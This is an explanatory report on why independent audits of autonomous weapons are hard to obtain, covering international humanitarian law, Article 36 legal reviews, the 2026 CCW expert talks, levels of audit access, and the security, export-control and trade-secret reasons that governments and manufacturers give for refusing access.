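# Independent audits of military autonomous systems: why access is refused and what outside scrutiny can show

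## What would an independent audit of an autonomous weapon examine?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some of these weapons are old and simple, and they need not use artificial intelligence. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes mines, guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range, and some munitions that circle over an area before they strike. Every autonomous weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a "target profile", a stored description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

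Outsiders want to examine these weapons because of that gap in the user's knowledge. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone independent of its maker and user. An audit of a rifle would be short because the soldier picks the target, but the auditor of an autonomous weapon has to find out how it responds to everything it might plausibly encounter.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

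A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target. In an invented example, the crew enters a rectangle of 20 by 15 kilometres and a time limit of 90 minutes, then launches the munition. A receiver on board measures the frequency and length of incoming radio pulses and the interval between them, and software compares these measurements with a stored library of military radars. If the match is close enough, the munition dives at the transmitter and explodes, without anyone approving the dive. If nothing matches within 90 minutes, it destroys itself over empty ground.

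States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafts possible rules. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of 18 December 2025, characterises such a system as one or more weapons that work as a unit with other technology and can find a target, choose it and attack it while no human operator intervenes in those steps. This includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a person and weapons that destroy objects without killing anyone. The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news item, gives the adopted characterisation in much the same terms.

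Hours before the adoption, the Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the Group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. He distinguished between attackers who determine a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, and attackers who name only a class and leave the system to determine which objects within it to engage. In the second case, the system stays within the characterisation, as the radar-seeking munition clearly does. Because the characterisation depends on capability, an auditor has to examine every mode the weapon has, including an autonomous mode that crews seldom switch on.

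A remotely operated weapon differs from an autonomous one because a person selects the target and decides to fire. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone remains under human control even when software helps it navigate or identify objects. The ICRC also holds that a weapon is not autonomous merely because it can navigate by itself or "lock on" to a target that a person has already defined.

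A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. It is not itself an autonomous weapon. An auditor of such a system would spend much of the time examining how long these people look at each proposal, how often they reject one, and what else they consult.

The categories are harder to tell apart in the field than on paper. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Such a drone could be mistaken for a remotely piloted one during most of its flight.

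### The legal standard

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law that limits how parties to a conflict fight. Three of its principles govern attacks.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
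- **Precautions in attack.** They must take feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

These duties fall on people. A crew that launches the radar-seeking munition cannot check the target as the munition dives, so the ICRC argues that the user must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. If its reading is right, the crew has to consider every radar that might transmit inside the rectangle during those 90 minutes.

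Radars are a relatively favourable case, because a military radar's status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The ICRC classes it as a military objective "by nature", like a tank or a warship. Other objects become military objectives only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes, a change that no stored profile of a bus would register.

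### Who might do the examining

Several kinds of organisation would want different things from such an audit. The ICRC works to protect people affected by armed conflict and to strengthen international humanitarian law. It talks to all sides, often in confidence, while publicly arguing for new treaty rules. An audit would help it tell a government privately which uses of a weapon endanger civilians.

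Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International are private organisations that investigate abuses, publish their findings and campaign. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called on governments to negotiate binding prohibitions and controls. The two organisations have no official standing with the armed forces they study, and their influence depends on publication, so an audit whose results they could not disclose would be of limited use to them.

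Airwars, a casualty monitor, compiles reports of civilian harm from individual strikes, using local media, social media and military statements. It starts from the people harmed and considers how a weapon works only if that helps explain a particular death. United Nations fact-finding missions are mandated, usually by the Human Rights Council, to investigate alleged violations in a given country or conflict and often to identify those responsible. Like Airwars, these missions were not set up to test weapons. They need evidence about an attack and the people behind it, which is narrower than a general assessment of the weapon.

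### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the system's owner grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access for AI systems in general, and its categories apply to weapons with small adjustments.

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, but not the inner workings. For the munition, this could mean a hangar, a signal generator and a receiver that displays "attack" or "no attack" for each signal. White-box access adds the inner workings, such as the code and, if the weapon uses machine learning, the model weights (the numbers set during training). Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding records: training data, test results, design documents and instructions for use. Casper and colleagues put source code in this last group. For a weapon, it fits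 better with the inner workings, because the code that triggers a dive based on a pulse measurement is the mechanism under examination.

Humanitarian organisations often have none of these and rely on post-deployment observation, which means studying a weapon's effects in the field without choosing its inputs or seeing its records. Suppose investigators find fragments of the munition beside a wrecked airport radar. The software may have misread the signal, or the crew may have loaded the wrong library or drawn the rectangle around the airport on purpose. Investigators cannot work out an error rate because they do not know how many other civilian radars the munition passed over without attacking. Nor can they repeat the flight with one thing changed. An auditor with black-box access could play the airport radar's signal to the receiver a thousand times, at different strengths, and count the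 attacks.

Black-box testing also has weaknesses. Casper and colleagues observe that there are too many possible inputs to cover, that results depend on how evaluators design the tests, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them. Unlike a test in a hangar, observation in war shows how a weapon behaves under real conditions. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. But observers can't choose which conditions the weapon faces.

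### Questions, records and tests

According to the ICRC, the performance of such a weapon depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurate the sensor is, how reliably the software or fuse triggers the strike, and how accurate the strike is. An auditor could request a record and run a test for each of these factors.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Test that would check the answer |
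|---|---|---|
| What triggers an attack? | The library of radar signatures, the matching threshold and the code that applies them | Play recorded and artificial signals to the receiver and note which ones start an attack |
| How often does it confuse a civilian radar with a military one? | Trial results, with the number of trials, the radar types and the conditions | Repeat the trials with civilian radars that the auditor chooses, including types the developer left out |
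| What limits can the user set? | Instructions for use, mission-planning software, training material for crews | Set an area and a time limit, then transmit a matching signal just outside each |
| What happens if the scene changes after launch? | Design documents for lost signals and aborted attacks; results of trials in changing conditions | Switch the signal off during the dive, start a second transmitter nearby, send an order to abort |
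| Does it behave the same way under jamming? | Reports of trials with electronic interference | Repeat the earlier tests with jammers and decoys |
| Is the weapon in the field the one that passed the tests? | Version history of the software and the signature library; the state's own legal reviews of the weapon and its modifications | Compare a munition taken from stock with the tested version |

The question about confusion needs the most care, because an error rate means little unless the auditor knows where the munition will be used. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recognises 95 per cent of military radars and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military. Along a busy coast with 2 military radars and 40 civilian ones, most of them on ships, it would make on average 1.9 correct matches (2 × 0.95) and 0.8 wrong ones (40 × 0.02), so about 30 per cent of its matches would be wrong.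 Inland, with 2 radars of each kind, only about 2 per cent would be wrong, yet the maker could truthfully advertise the same 2 per cent error rate in both places. The auditor also needs to know how many trials the rate is based on. Even after 100 independent trials without a mistake, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

If a manufacturer sells the same model of radar to an air force and to a civil aviation authority, the pulses may be identical, and no receiver could then tell the two radars apart. The weapon could correctly match a civilian radar's pulses to an entry in its signature library and still carry out an unlawful strike. To find this problem, the auditor has to read the library and ask how each entry got there, because a black-box test alone would not reveal an entry's origin.

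An auditor could use the list of user limits in the GGE's draft of December 2025, which covers the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope, the number of engagements, and a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction. The auditor would check whether the software enforces each limit or whether it is only advice in the manual. A 90-minute limit that a crew can override with one keystroke protects civilians less than one that the fuse enforces.

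The gap between launch and strike is dangerous because the scene can change. If the military radar goes silent while the munition is diving, the software might break off the attack, steer for the last known position, or switch to the next strongest signal, which could come from a fishing boat. Each response is a design choice that was probably written down. Field trials may never have tested a case with a fishing boat nearby, so the auditor could learn more from the design documents and code than from the trial results.

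Even full access to the munition would answer only part of the legal question. Whether an attack was proportionate depends on what the commander knew and expected about that area on that day, and whether the precautions were adequate depends on what was feasible. To judge either, an auditor would need the mission file, which contains the rectangle marking the area, the time limit, the crew's information about civilian radars, and the reasons for launching.

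### Criteria that states have not agreed

An audit needs stated criteria, and the GGE nearly supplied some. Its draft report of July 2026 included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states in its working paper to keep these requirements. An auditor could have based a test or a request for records on each. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the final report dropped all references to the four qualities and to design and development. It
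names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until then, an auditor would have to derive detailed criteria from the general rules of IHL, and a government that disliked the result could dispute the criteria as well as the findings. Some governments are already resisting disclosure. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated when the GGE adopted its report that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets.

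## Does the law give outsiders a right to inspect these weapons?

No treaty in force entitles a humanitarian organisation to examine an autonomous weapon, its software or its test records, so Türkiye gave up nothing with its statement to the GGE. The law of war requires most states to examine their own new weapons and gives the ICRC a right to enter prison camps, but neither rule gives an outsider the right to see a weapon.

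### The legal review

The main rule on new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using that weapon would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that party. More than 170 states are parties. The duty applies to states that import weapons as well as those that make them. A state that buys the radar-seeking munition described earlier needs its own review, because it may be bound by different treaties from the seller and may plan to fly the munition over a busier coast.

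The reviewers first check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, as a CCW protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. They then apply the general rules, under which a weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, or if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The design and some firing trials may settle most of this for a rifle cartridge, but to review the munition, the lawyers would need much the same trial results and design documents as an auditor. They might approve it on condition that crews never use it near a civil airport.

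A completed review could answer many of an outside auditor's questions, but Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish it or show it to anyone. Some governments have publicly described their review procedures, though they rarely release the reviews. If a defence ministry tells a humanitarian organisation that it has reviewed a weapon, the organisation usually can't find out what the reviewers tested or whether they attached conditions.

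The article also does not set up a body to check that reviews take place. No official register lists the states that carry them out, and public counts have generally found at most a few dozen states with a known procedure. Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to which states have one. In the GGE's final week, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones.

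### The United States

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule. The Department of Defense has nonetheless required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, shortly before the Protocol was adopted. In 2012 it first issued Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on autonomous weapons. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, cites the version of 25 January 2023, which suggests that it was still current when he wrote.

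The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. Most new autonomous weapons must be approved twice by senior officials, who need evidence of realistic testing and of a legal review. The first approval comes before formal development and the second before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approval if there is an urgent military need.

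The 2023 version of the directive includes the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. One of these, traceability, calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, so that the department's own relevant personnel understand the technology. The principle gives outside organisations no right of access, and the department can rewrite the directive without the consent of Congress.

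The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the defence department to report each year to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can therefore learn things that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch have no power to demand. But they receive the department's own account, and an auditor would need much more access than that.

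### The right to visit prisoners

By contrast, Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention gives ICRC delegates access to all places where a state holds prisoners of war, and Article 143 of the Fourth Convention gives them similar access to civilians interned or detained in an international armed conflict. The delegates choose which places to visit and can talk to detainees without witnesses. The detaining state may not restrict how often they visit or how long they stay. It can refuse a visit only for imperative military necessity, and then only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

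These articles apply to wars between states and to occupation. In a civil war, the ICRC may offer its services under Article 3, which is common to all four Conventions, but the parties do not have to accept.

Governments sometimes deny access even when a treaty requires it. The ICRC has said repeatedly since 2022 that it has not been able to reach all the prisoners of war in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. It can at least cite a treaty article that the detaining state has accepted, but it has no equivalent to cite when a defence ministry declines to open a munition's software to inspection.

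The ICRC cannot get around this by visiting prisoners. If the enemy captured the crew that launched the munition, an ICRC delegate could ask them in private about food, medical care and letters home. But the visit is meant to protect the prisoners, and the ICRC would soon lose its access if it used such conversations to collect technical information about weapons.

Some disarmament treaties give inspectors access to military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit sites that governments have declared, and any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of another site on a different party's territory. But those parties have renounced chemical weapons altogether, so the inspectors look for stocks that should not exist or confirm that a government has destroyed the ones it declared. An inspector of autonomous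 weapons would study arms that the owner considers lawful and intends to keep using. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no inspectorate.

### The Fact-Finding Commission

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can investigate after an attack. Its fifteen independent members can examine alleged grave breaches and other serious violations of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. At first sight, the Commission seems well suited to investigating a disputed strike by an autonomous weapon.

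The Commission's powers depend heavily on consent. About 75 states have accepted its competence in advance, and any of them can request an enquiry into the conduct of another. In any other case, the Commission needs the agreement of the governments concerned. It invites the parties to produce evidence but cannot compel them to hand over software or mission files. It may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to.

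Private organisations cannot start an enquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity called for the Commission to investigate, and the Commission offered its services to the United States and Afghanistan. Neither government gave the necessary consent. The American military investigated the attack itself and released a redacted report in 2016.

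The Commission began its first mission only in 2017, some 26 years after its creation, and by a different route. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked it to lead a forensic investigation after an explosion killed a paramedic in one of the OSCE's monitoring vehicles in eastern Ukraine. The investigators concluded that the vehicle had probably hit an anti-tank mine. They could examine the wreck and the crater because the OSCE owned the vehicle and wanted to know the cause of the explosion. An air force whose munition had struck a civilian radar would have much less reason to invite them.

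### Civil AI law

Recent laws on artificial intelligence give regulators of civilian systems the kind of access that auditors of weapons lack. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, national market surveillance authorities will be entitled to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They will also be able to obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and other means of testing have proved insufficient.

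The EU AI Act does not cover weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever carries out the activity, so it covers private manufacturers as well as armies. Because it depends on purpose, a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a civilian customer must comply with the Act for the civilian use. A regulator might then see some of the code that a weapon also uses, but it would have to keep what it learned confidential and would have no authority to examine how the army had adapted the software.

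The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives outsiders even less basis for demanding an inspection, because Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence from the treaty's scope.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

This left the GGE as the main place where states might have accepted new duties. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states agreed on the GGE's text. The text is not binding, but it contains elements that states could later put into an instrument. Several delegations stressed during the final week that they were not negotiating a treaty.

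The December 2025 draft had been modest on legal reviews. It stated that governments should carry them out, and it encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information. This exchange would have excluded the ICRC and private organisations. It also concerned methods of review, so even participating governments might have learned nothing about a particular weapon.

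Britain's delegate nevertheless thought the exchange was the most valuable part of the paragraph, because it could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the Group to delete a phrase that presented the recommended measures as additions to states' legal obligations, pointing out that Article 36 already requires reviews.

By the afternoon of 4 September, the paragraph on reviews used the word "must". Türkiye, which is not party to Additional Protocol I, accepted this on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. It added, according to the United Nations transcript, that its acceptance should not count as recognition of a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Chair had amended the paragraph the day before to accommodate what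 he called "varying national obligations". On Türkiye's reading, the paragraph creates no duty for states outside the Protocol and leaves the existing duty of its parties unchanged.

Delegates also argued about modified weapons. Russia wanted to delete a separate provision on reviewing modifications, arguing that the ordinary legal review already covered them. Ukraine defended the provision as a safeguard against misuse, and Britain proposed that it cover changes with a "material" impact on how a weapon selects and engages targets. If the manufacturer of the radar-seeking munition sends a new signature library every month, a high threshold for "material" would let most of the updates reach the front without legal review.

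The December 2025 draft did not contain the words "traceability" or "explainability". By July 2026 both were back in the text alongside predictability and reliability, and Pakistan's delegate defended all four in a debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026). He argued that commanders can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if it behaves predictably and consistently. He added that after an incident, nobody can investigate effectively or establish individual responsibility unless the weapon is traceable and explainable. Russia objected that it was still unclear what the terms meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions.

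Britain said that traceability, in technical usage, means the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and it suggested keeping only the closely related word "explainability". In another session, a University of Nottingham representative defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviours (United Nations, 2026). For the munition, that would mean a log of the pulses it received, the library entry it matched them to, and the moment it began to dive. An auditor who could read such a log would know far more about a strike than one who had only the weapon's fragments.

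The Chair's 3 September draft kept the traceability requirement but dropped explainability, and Chile and Stop Killer Robots both regretted the omission. Human Rights Watch found none of the four terms in the adopted report. According to the United Nations transcript, when the Chair presented that report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, he said its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. A government could argue that it meets this requirement by training its crews well. It would not have to keep a log, so outsiders might have no record to inspect.

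The Group was far from accepting external investigation, as its debate on incidents shows. The December draft required states to ensure "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of IHL. The Chair later clarified that this concerned only a state's own use of the weapons. Russia still called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in domestic affairs and asked the Group to remove it. Pakistan saw no problem, because the mechanisms were to be internal and the text prescribed no forum, procedure or institution. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate reflects customary law and does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction.

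On 3 September, the Chair told delegates that he had reduced the paragraph to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Delegates were still finishing the report the next evening, so the adopted wording may differ from that draft. The disagreement had mostly been about how firmly to oblige governments to investigate themselves. None of these delegations asked for outside investigators to have a right to see the weapon.

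### The Review Conference and the case for a treaty

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority of countries supported binding rules while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument, and it leaves open whether that instrument will be legally binding.

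This mandate is weaker than the proposal but stronger than the mandates before it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recounts that the previous Review Conference, in 2021, told experts only to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures over ten days of meetings. From 2023, the GGE had to formulate elements of an instrument. It now has to develop the instrument itself. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told reporters the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

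Opponents of a treaty start from the undisputed point that IHL already applies to these weapons. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them. The United States argued, more specifically, that parts of the GGE's draft misstated IHL or exceeded the CCW's scope, and it would not support a new prohibition on conduct that was already prohibited. Türkiye opposed using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

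Austria answered that general rules leave too much to national interpretation. It warned the same committee that many different national approaches could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. In its August working paper, the ICRC wanted a treaty to do more than restate IHL, and proposed additional limits on what autonomous weapons may target. Support for negotiations was broad even before the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

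The opponents' argument has an obvious gap for someone who wants to inspect a weapon. Existing law restrains the user of an autonomous weapon, but it leaves the owning state to review the weapon and, in most cases, to investigate its strikes. An outsider who doubts the result has no legal means of checking it. The treaty's supporters have not proposed to close this gap either. The December 2025 draft contained no provision for external inspection, and the ICRC did not request one in its August list of additions. Such a treaty would give auditors firmer criteria. If it restored traceability, it might also ensure that useful records existed, but access to them would still depend on the owner.

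A single government can block a decision in the CCW, so negotiators could go further outside it. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that states had used independent processes to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Article 8 of the landmine treaty allows its parties to send a fact-finding mission to a member state suspected of a violation for up to 14 days, though the host may protect sensitive equipment and information. This procedure applies only to states that have joined the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China never have.

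## Why do armed forces and manufacturers refuse detailed access?

No treaty requires a defence ministry to give auditors access, but domestic law may require it to give reasons for withholding records. In the United Kingdom, anyone can request documents from the Ministry of Defence under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If the ministry refuses, it must cite an exemption in the Act, and the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and then appeal to a tribunal. For most of the exemptions it uses, the ministry must also show that withholding the information serves the public better than disclosing it. Few of the published cases concern autonomous weapons, so much of the evidence comes from cases about remotely piloted drones, exercises and legal advice.

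### What an enemy could learn

The armed forces' best argument is that an enemy who knows what triggers or confuses a weapon can evade or deceive it. An enemy with the radar-seeking munition's signature library and matching threshold could change how its radars transmit, or build decoys that the munition would attack. It might even be able to lead the munition towards a civilian transmitter, so humanitarian organisations have their own reason not to want these details published.

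A leak would also be hard to repair. Designers can publish encryption methods because security depends on a key that the user can quickly replace. A sensor threshold has no such key, so the manufacturer would have to change and retest the software, and every munition in store would remain vulnerable until it was updated.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) supports arms control but acknowledges the objection that inspections may reveal a state's weaknesses for an adversary to exploit. It concludes that governments would have to agree which components inspectors may see, such as model weights, code, training data and logs.

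British law exempts information from disclosure if releasing it would be likely to harm the capability, effectiveness or security of the armed forces. In *Ministry of Defence* (2023), the ICO let the ministry use this exemption to withhold most of its information about a Reaper drone strike in Syria in October 2021. But the ministry sometimes claims more secrecy than it needs. *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2025) describes how it withheld two reports on an emergency exercise called Astral Bend in full, then released them with redactions. The ICO upheld the redactions, but the rest of the text had evidently been safe to publish.

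The US Department of Defense has extended the security argument to facts that are harmless on their own. On 30 July 2026, it took 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports off its public website, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

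AI does make it easier to search thousands of pages for a pattern. But foreign intelligence services had 25 years to copy these reports, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group in Washington, has since put an archive of them online. The restriction will therefore hide future reports more effectively than old ones. The argument for it also has no obvious limit, because almost any fact about a weapon could contribute to a profile of its weaknesses.

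### Classification and clearance

Officials classify a document because they expect its release to damage national security, so this reason for refusing access is mostly the same as the security argument. But to read a classified trial report, an auditor also needs a security clearance, an official reason to see it, and a secure room to read it in. Clearance usually depends on citizenship and a government sponsor, which rules out most staff at an international organisation. Even an auditor who qualified would have to promise not to reveal the contents.

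One sensitive paragraph can keep an entire report secret unless someone separates it from the rest. Governments do this when they want to or when somebody presses them. The ministry gave a requester a redacted copy of the 2017 British rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, and in March 2025 the ICO agreed that the redacted passages could stay hidden. If a government can release part of its rules of engagement, it could probably release part of a munition's instructions for use.

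American auditors do much the same. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, produced a classified report on munitions stocks in September 2026 and later a public one, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says*.

Officials can also restrict documents they have not classified. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked publication of the GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information". According to The Straits Times, this was the first time that had happened since the GAO began these assessments more than 20 years earlier. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal a breach of the law or prevent embarrassment, but people without clearance have little way to check whether officials comply.

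### Export controls and allies' information

The armed force that uses a weapon often does not own the information an auditor wants. Britain's Reaper drones, for example, came from an American company. Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, giving controlled technical data to a foreigner counts as an export, even inside the United States. A European air force that bought a radar-seeking munition from an American manufacturer would probably need the US government's permission to show the design documents to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

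Governments worry that someone could use the data to copy the weapon, and that an ally whose secrets leaked might stop sharing them. British freedom of information law has a separate exemption for harm to international relations, and the Information Commissioner's Office accepted it alongside the defence exemption in the Syrian drone strike case.

These are serious reasons for a buyer to protect design documents, code and allied intelligence. But the American regulations do not treat general descriptions of a weapon, or basic marketing information about its function, as technical data. The US government can also license the release of controlled information. A buyer normally does not need permission to disclose its own decisions, such as whether crews may launch the munition near a civil airport, or whether its lawyers have reviewed it. If the seller will not let even the buyer see how the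 munition selects a target, the buyer should doubt its own legal review.

### Trade secrets

Manufacturers have invested heavily in source code, training data and sensor design, and a competitor who obtained them could build a similar weapon at lower cost. Governments also make this argument on behalf of their industries, as Türkiye did when the GGE adopted its report.

Some military customers struggle to get technical information from their own suppliers, and an outside auditor has far less bargaining power than a customer such as the US Army. In the United States, the House and Senate both put "right to repair" provisions, which would help the services fix more of their own equipment, into their defence bills for fiscal year 2027. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms would make it into the final law, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts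 Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

Still, companies routinely show trade secrets to people who sign confidentiality agreements, and regulators under the EU's AI Act will have a similar duty to keep them confidential. A manufacturer can reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, but it has a weaker case against an independent one who works on the manufacturer's premises and takes no copies. A poor trial result might cost the company sales, but buyers have reason to want to see a result that could change their decision.

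Manufacturers often advertise what their products do in general but protect the details. The British Ministry of Defence gave the campaign group Drone Wars UK information about its artificial intelligence projects after a freedom-of-information request. Drone Wars UK's *MoD abruptly ends responding to FoI requests on UK drone operations* links to an account of these projects, which includes a graphic from the company Roke showing a "decision making module" that combines sensor data to detect, classify and identify targets. The graphic falls far short of an audit, but it showed the public which kinds of targeting software to ask about.

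### Findings as evidence

Governments seldom say they are refusing access because the findings might be used in court. The worry is easier to see when they claim legal professional privilege, which protects confidential advice between lawyers and clients. The ICO, in *Ministry of Defence* (2022), let the ministry use this exemption to withhold all its legal advice on whether a higher ceiling for Britain's nuclear stockpile was consistent with international law.

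Lawyers for the group then called Rights Watch (UK) tried to obtain the advice behind a British drone strike that killed two British citizens, Reyaad Khan and Ruhul Amin, in August 2015. In a decision published in January 2018, the Upper Tribunal held that the government could not apply the exemption for security bodies to the advice as a whole. It still refused to order disclosure, as Rights and Security International's *Upper tribunal rejects the UK government's blanket national security claim* explains.

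One reasonable argument for some secrecy is that people may be less candid if they expect disclosure. A lawyer who expects a legal opinion to appear in the newspapers may leave out doubts, and an engineer who expects to be sued may not report a fault. The US Air Force addresses this after serious aircraft accidents by running two investigations. Witnesses can speak in confidence to safety investigators, who try to prevent another accident, while a separate board establishes the facts for a report that the Air Force can publish. A state could similarly keep a crew's statements about a munition confidential and still disclose when the munition dived and what it dived at.

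Manufacturers have some protection from lawsuits in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many design-defect claims, provided they followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

Legal exposure therefore justifies keeping legal advice and some witness statements confidential, but not trial figures or an attack log. States have a duty to investigate war crimes, so they can hardly claim a legitimate interest in hiding evidence of them.

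### Keeping rivals unsure

An armed force may also want to keep its rivals uncertain about what a weapon can do. A rival that does not know the range of an anti-radar munition has to protect its radars over a wider area. If it does not know the munition's failure rate, it has to assume the munition works, so secrecy can also hide an unreliable weapon.

In 2017, Chris Cole, the founder of Drone Wars UK, asked a tribunal to make the British defence ministry reveal how many armed drones it had deployed against the Islamic State group, and where. The ministry already released this information for crewed aircraft. According to Drone Wars UK's *Information tribunal dismisses Drone Wars appeal over British drone secrecy* (2017), the tribunal accepted that there was a clear public interest in disclosure but found a stronger one in withholding the information. The First-tier Tribunal (2017) also wrote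 a closed judgment that Cole was not allowed to read.

Governments sometimes change their minds about which figures need this protection. An earlier First-tier Tribunal decision records that the ministry gave a requester yearly totals of weapons released from British Reapers in Afghanistan. The ministry answered similar requests for statistics from 2010 until January 2023, when it abruptly stopped. Drone Wars UK's *Drone Wars urges transparency and public oversight of UK military operations* describes the group's attempt to overturn the decision to stop.

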